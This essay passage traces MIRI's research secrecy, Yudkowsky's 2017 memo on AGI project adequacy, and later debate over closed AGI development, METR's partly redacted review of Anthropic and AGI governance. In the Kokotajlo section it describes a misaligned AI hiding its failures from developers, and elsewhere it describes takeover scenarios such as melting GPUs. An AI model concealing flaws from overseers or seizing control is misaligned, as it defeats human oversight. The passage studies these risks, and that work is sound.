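Two years later, Taylor (2021) described MIRI's secrecy from the inside in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) She wrote that MIRI had told researchers not even to ask what their colleagues were working on, because anyone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She had also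 felt pressure not to publish a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that serious discussion of the subject would make AGI arrive sooner.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in places. He broadly endorsed the recollections of a former colleague who had been at MIRI for almost the same period. The colleague agreed that MIRI had become more secretive, but did not remember any ban on knowing in broad terms what other people were doing. Taylor linked the secrecy to the belief that AGI was near, but the colleague thought the main worry was the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which somebody would immediately use any new advance.

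Soares recalled that the researchers had wanted to do some closed work and then got stuck on the details. They debated, for instance, whether one project could name its members if others might want to hide theirs. He told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they could get back to research. Taylor remembered the rule as an instruction from above, which she heard at a meeting and complained about. She thought MIRI might have changed it later, and said that Yudkowsky had recently not disputed that it was once the policy. Their memories differ on who wanted the rule and how strict it was, but everyone agrees that MIRI had begun to keep some research secret by 2017, well before it announced the public policy.

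Readers also argued about whether such a rule makes sense. Several pointed out that it is normal in military and intelligence work, where people learn only what they need for their own jobs. Even trustworthy people sometimes slip, and dividing up the information limits how much any one of them can give away. An organisation that waits until it has a dangerous secret may also be too late to set up the rules. Taylor answered that this rule hid only who was working on secret projects, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build an AI. Researchers could have said they were working on something secret without saying what.

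Taylor's argument is stronger, partly because MIRI said in 2018 that it wanted researchers to share ideas freely with one another and consider the dangers only before telling outsiders. A rule against asking colleagues about their work would remove much of the benefit of sharing freely. The memo has the same problem, because a project with adequate closure gives information only to those who need it, and somebody has to guess in advance who will need what. Taylor left in 2017, though, so her account can't show how MIRI worked under the later policy.

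### Paying for work that nobody can read

MIRI warned in 2018 that donors would find it harder to know whether its work was worth supporting, but they kept giving. In 2020, the year the programme failed, MIRI received $4.38 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year.

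The grants show that MIRI could raise money while keeping its work secret, but they are poor evidence that donors could judge that work. More than two thirds of the year's money came from Open Philanthropy. A funder of that size can probably question the researchers in private, which someone giving $100 cannot do. Small donors could read the work that MIRI published, such as Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings. But MIRI cautioned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

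The problem still troubled potential donors years later. On an effective-charity forum, one of them asked MIRI for a list of its recent outputs and budgets. For projects too dangerous to describe, the donor wanted at least the hours worked, the type of project and whether it was still going. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted to try many odd things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one, and not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give MIRI less money. This is candid, but it means that donors have to trust MIRI's people, much as the memo's readers had to take Yudkowsky's word on who had alignment mindset.

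### The memo comes out

MIRI published the memo in May 2022, four and a half years after Yudkowsky wrote it. People at MIRI had tried to rewrite it for publication and failed. By 2022 MIRI had also come to favor more candid public discussion, and its leaders were no longer focused on alignment research. So it released the original, adding reminders that the views dated from 2017.

The published version opens with a story about Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general in the First World War. He lost hundreds of thousands of men in frontal assaults on trenches defended by barbed wire and machine guns, and when his soldiers began to desert in large numbers, he had some of them executed. The story illustrates how slowly people give up obsolete methods when they face a new kind of problem.

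Until 2022 the public had only MIRI's one-sentence version of the list, so most people who joined OpenAI or DeepMind in those years had not seen Yudkowsky's grades or his reasons for them.

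## The argument over closed AGI projects, 2021 to 2026

Once the memo was public, readers could argue with its preference for secrecy. In 2022, a commenter, CronoDAS, replied to Yudkowsky, "fairly allergic to secrecy" because it encourages groupthink. Closure reduces the number of people who understand a project and can warn its leaders before they do something stupid. At the time this point applied mostly to hypothetical projects, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were keeping important facts about their progress to themselves.

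### Does secrecy make mistakes likelier?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, developed the same worry in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it, and he expected the delay to grow. As AI took over the research, fewer people would need to know about it, and leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and rivals racing harder to catch up.

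A few dozen people would then be responsible for aligning the newest system and for judging whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss as implausible and which solutions cost too much. Kokotajlo compared this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued briefly and concluded that the test was safe. He expected equally momentous arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation", and few outside experts to help, because each one might leak information.

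Developers can find and fix most alignment failures, but some failures would lead the system to hide them. Once such a system has wide access and is more capable than people, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result of secret development was a misaligned superhuman AI that the small group in charge believed was aligned.

He had once opposed openness for much the same reason as Scott Alexander, but changed his mind when he came to think that developers were racing anyway. He thought rivals would go about as fast as they could whatever anyone announced, and the Chinese government would find out through spying. He pointed out that Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was hidden from Congress.

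Kokotajlo wanted companies to be more open about their AI without releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it. Under his proposal, once its AI passed some benchmark score, a company would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that it was not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. He thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the system, though the same few people would still make the decisions.

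In the discussion of *Training AGI in Secret*, one commenter objected that these disclosures could speed up rivals considerably. Competitors could infer from internal scores which research directions were working, use the scores to help raise money, and train their own models on the outputs of the model they had access to. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry basically knew what was happening already, while everyone else could dismiss it as hype. There was also a worry that a transparency rule would pass knowledge from careful developers to reckless ones if the companies that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety.

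In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried a narrower version of Kokotajlo's proposal. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", almost the same wording as the objection to Kokotajlo's proposal.

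The missing evidence matters because readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the rate of progress has hardly changed or nearly tripled. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

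METR's access still exposed weaknesses in what Anthropic had told the public. Brinsa notes that in August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Reviewing an earlier report in May, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. These were errors of reasoning and presentation, and nobody has shown that they led to a dangerous decision. But it took a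 handful of outsiders to find them, and they are the sort of mistake Kokotajlo expected insiders to miss.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Disclosure can also help rivals become safer as well as faster. Cotra pointed out that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.

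In November, a committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a much weaker reason to refuse this second request, because a confidential copy would help other developers only if somebody leaked it.

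Kokotajlo wanted to take a middle course by publishing evidence about risk while protecting the technology. This is difficult because some of the best evidence of how fast a company is moving also shows others how to move faster. Realistically, that evidence has to stay confidential, and the choice is how many people can read it.

### Can a closed group be trusted with the power?

Mitchell Porter, who objected in 2022 that the memo's plan was to take over the world, also asked how the operators of the first AGI would stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky answered that they could use it to melt every computing cluster with more than four GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He did not favour this, but used it to show how drastic the act would have to be, because he thought anything powerful enough to work was outside what people would discuss politically.

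Porter replied that melting GPUs would not work forever, since there are other ways to compute. The operators would have to keep intervening, and would become a kind of world government that would be greatly tempted to use AGI for other purposes.

Rob Bensinger thought the phrase "taking over the world" was misleading because it suggests conquerors fighting over a limited prize. In the situation he imagined, everyone dies if nobody acts. The universe has more than enough resources for everyone, so whoever acts gains little by being the one to do it, and would already have committed to a plan that did not favour their own values. Going straight to CEV, as Porter wanted, would also grab "the world's steering wheel", with less time to decide where to go. Bensinger suspected that he and Porter disagreed only about how hard CEV was. Porter said he also doubted that anyone could safely stop the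 world while they worked it out.

Bensinger responds well to the concern that AGI project leaders will be driven by greed, but less well to the concern that they will be driven by fear. Kokotajlo gave the example of leaders who made reckless decisions on the way to AGI and might face trial if they gave up power. They could ask their AI how to avoid a trial, and the abundance of the universe would not reassure them. Kokotajlo also expected them to involve the president early, so that the president would regard any later whistleblower as a traitor. He had once thought the best protection was for good people to get AGI first, but now believed that even good people would be tempted.

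Openness may not solve this either. A commenter replying to Kokotajlo argued that power will belong to whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligence. If the developers keep quiet, they choose the goals themselves, and if they tell the president, he chooses. If they go public and try to set up a democratic process, the government may take it over, and nobody has a faithful way to combine the preferences of billions of people. The commenter saw only three options: trust a small group, leave the outcome to some unstable process, or stop. Another commenter suggested pausing until people had found a fair method and written it into law. The first answered that governments already ignore many governance ideas that look great on paper.

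The objection is correct about who sets the goals, but Kokotajlo claimed only that a small group would find it harder to seize power if the rest of society knew what was going on. Openness could help prevent this even if it didn't settle whose values the AI should follow.

Anthropic set out its legal arrangements when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes a company in which public shareholders have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote.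 Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This does much to solve the problem that worried Yudkowsky in 2017, that people who did not understand the danger might overrule those who did. Nobody can buy enough shares on the stock market to make Anthropic release its AI. The arrangement does much less about Porter's problem. The pledges reduce the founders' financial motive but leave their power intact, so outsiders have to rely on the trust to restrain them.

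Legal power over a board may also have little effect in a crisis. OpenAI's non-profit board used its clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The memo called for both legal and practical control, and nobody outside Anthropic can know whether its trust has practical control until the trust tries to overrule the founders.

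### Can a project keep its secrets and its lead?

Ofer's warning about the memo was that researchers can quit and take what they know to a competitor. By then, former OpenAI staff had already founded Anthropic, in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. A company can forbid departing staff to take files, but they will still remember which ideas worked. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, where employers generally can't enforce agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor.

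Governments can also recruit spies inside a project. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that scientists leaked atomic secrets to the Soviet Union to keep any one country from dictating to the rest. If so, a secret AGI project has a recruitment problem, because Yudkowsky asks for people who care about everyone's good, and some of them may decide that it is wrong for their own employer to have a monopoly.

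When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to protect its model weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. This roughly matches one part of the memo's "adequate" grade, which also allows for theft by a government that makes a special effort. Anthropic falls short of the rest of the grade, because Yudkowsky wanted government-style screening for everyone and an AGI cut off from the outside world, while Anthropic sells access to its models over the internet. Anthropic has had 18 months to improve since then, but its models have also become much more valuable to steal.

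Outside review can make mistakes less likely, but it can also make theft more likely because the reviewers become another target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Two months later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's.

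Public evidence suggests that leads are now very short. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up.

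The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gap represents a little over four months of progress, or about two if the rate has doubled. Anthropic's visible lead lasted eight days, while the memo's two-year lead would be 28 points at the older rate.

A company's real lead may be longer, because its best models may be unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once its internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one has had its model for nine months and the other for three, the two ends of Kokotajlo's range. The first company is six months ahead. That lead would be valuable, but it is only a quarter of what Yudkowsky asks for in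 the memo. The company would also have to use those months to check its work, when it could be training its next model.

### Is there a good project to join?

Yudkowsky had come to doubt that a few careful projects would be enough. In the 2021 discussion that MIRI published, he said that in the best case, only a very few developers would have AGI for the first three months to two years. They might agree not to scale it up to a dangerous level, but others would then get the technology, and at least one would destroy the world. Better coordination among the leading projects could therefore only delay this, and somebody would still have to use an aligned AGI to stop everyone else.

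A project could meet all the memo's organisational requirements and still not know how to use its lead, because using it required a solution to alignment. MIRI no longer expected to find one in time. Bensinger wrote that by 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no research direction promising enough to work on themselves.

By January 2024 MIRI had turned to policy and public communication, aiming to convince the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide. A halt needs far more political agreement than a single good project does, and governments would have to monitor one another to enforce it. But officials would only have to accept that nobody can align an AGI yet, which takes less judgement than recognising who can. A halt also avoids the worst of Porter's problem, since no group would have an AGI to rule with.

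Some of the people running AGI projects now want to go more slowly, though they have not proposed stopping. White told the British committee that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and had since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo, too, thought a serious slowdown would need international coordination.

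On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave researchers blunter advice in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The memo gives one reason to agree with him. A talented person who joins an inadequate project adds to its resources and helps it race, even if she can't improve its command or its alignment mindset. Without authority, she may use up her colleagues' goodwill before she fixes much, like the security adviser at Yudkowsky's drone company. Outside the project, she could work for an evaluator. Anthropic itself says that evaluators need people with expertise who hold no equity in the company.

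The best argument against resigning comes from Kokotajlo's picture of a few dozen people judging a secret AGI. If the most careful of them leave, the executives will still make their decisions, but with worse advice. Evaluators also depend on people inside the companies. METR's assessment, for example, drew on interviews with Anthropic's researchers.

The case for staying is strong for someone who can delay a release or whose objections the leaders act on. It is much weaker for a researcher who mainly improves the models, however worried she is about them. Kokotajlo's proposal to let employees criticise the safety case in public would make staying more worthwhile, because they could warn outsiders without resigning first.
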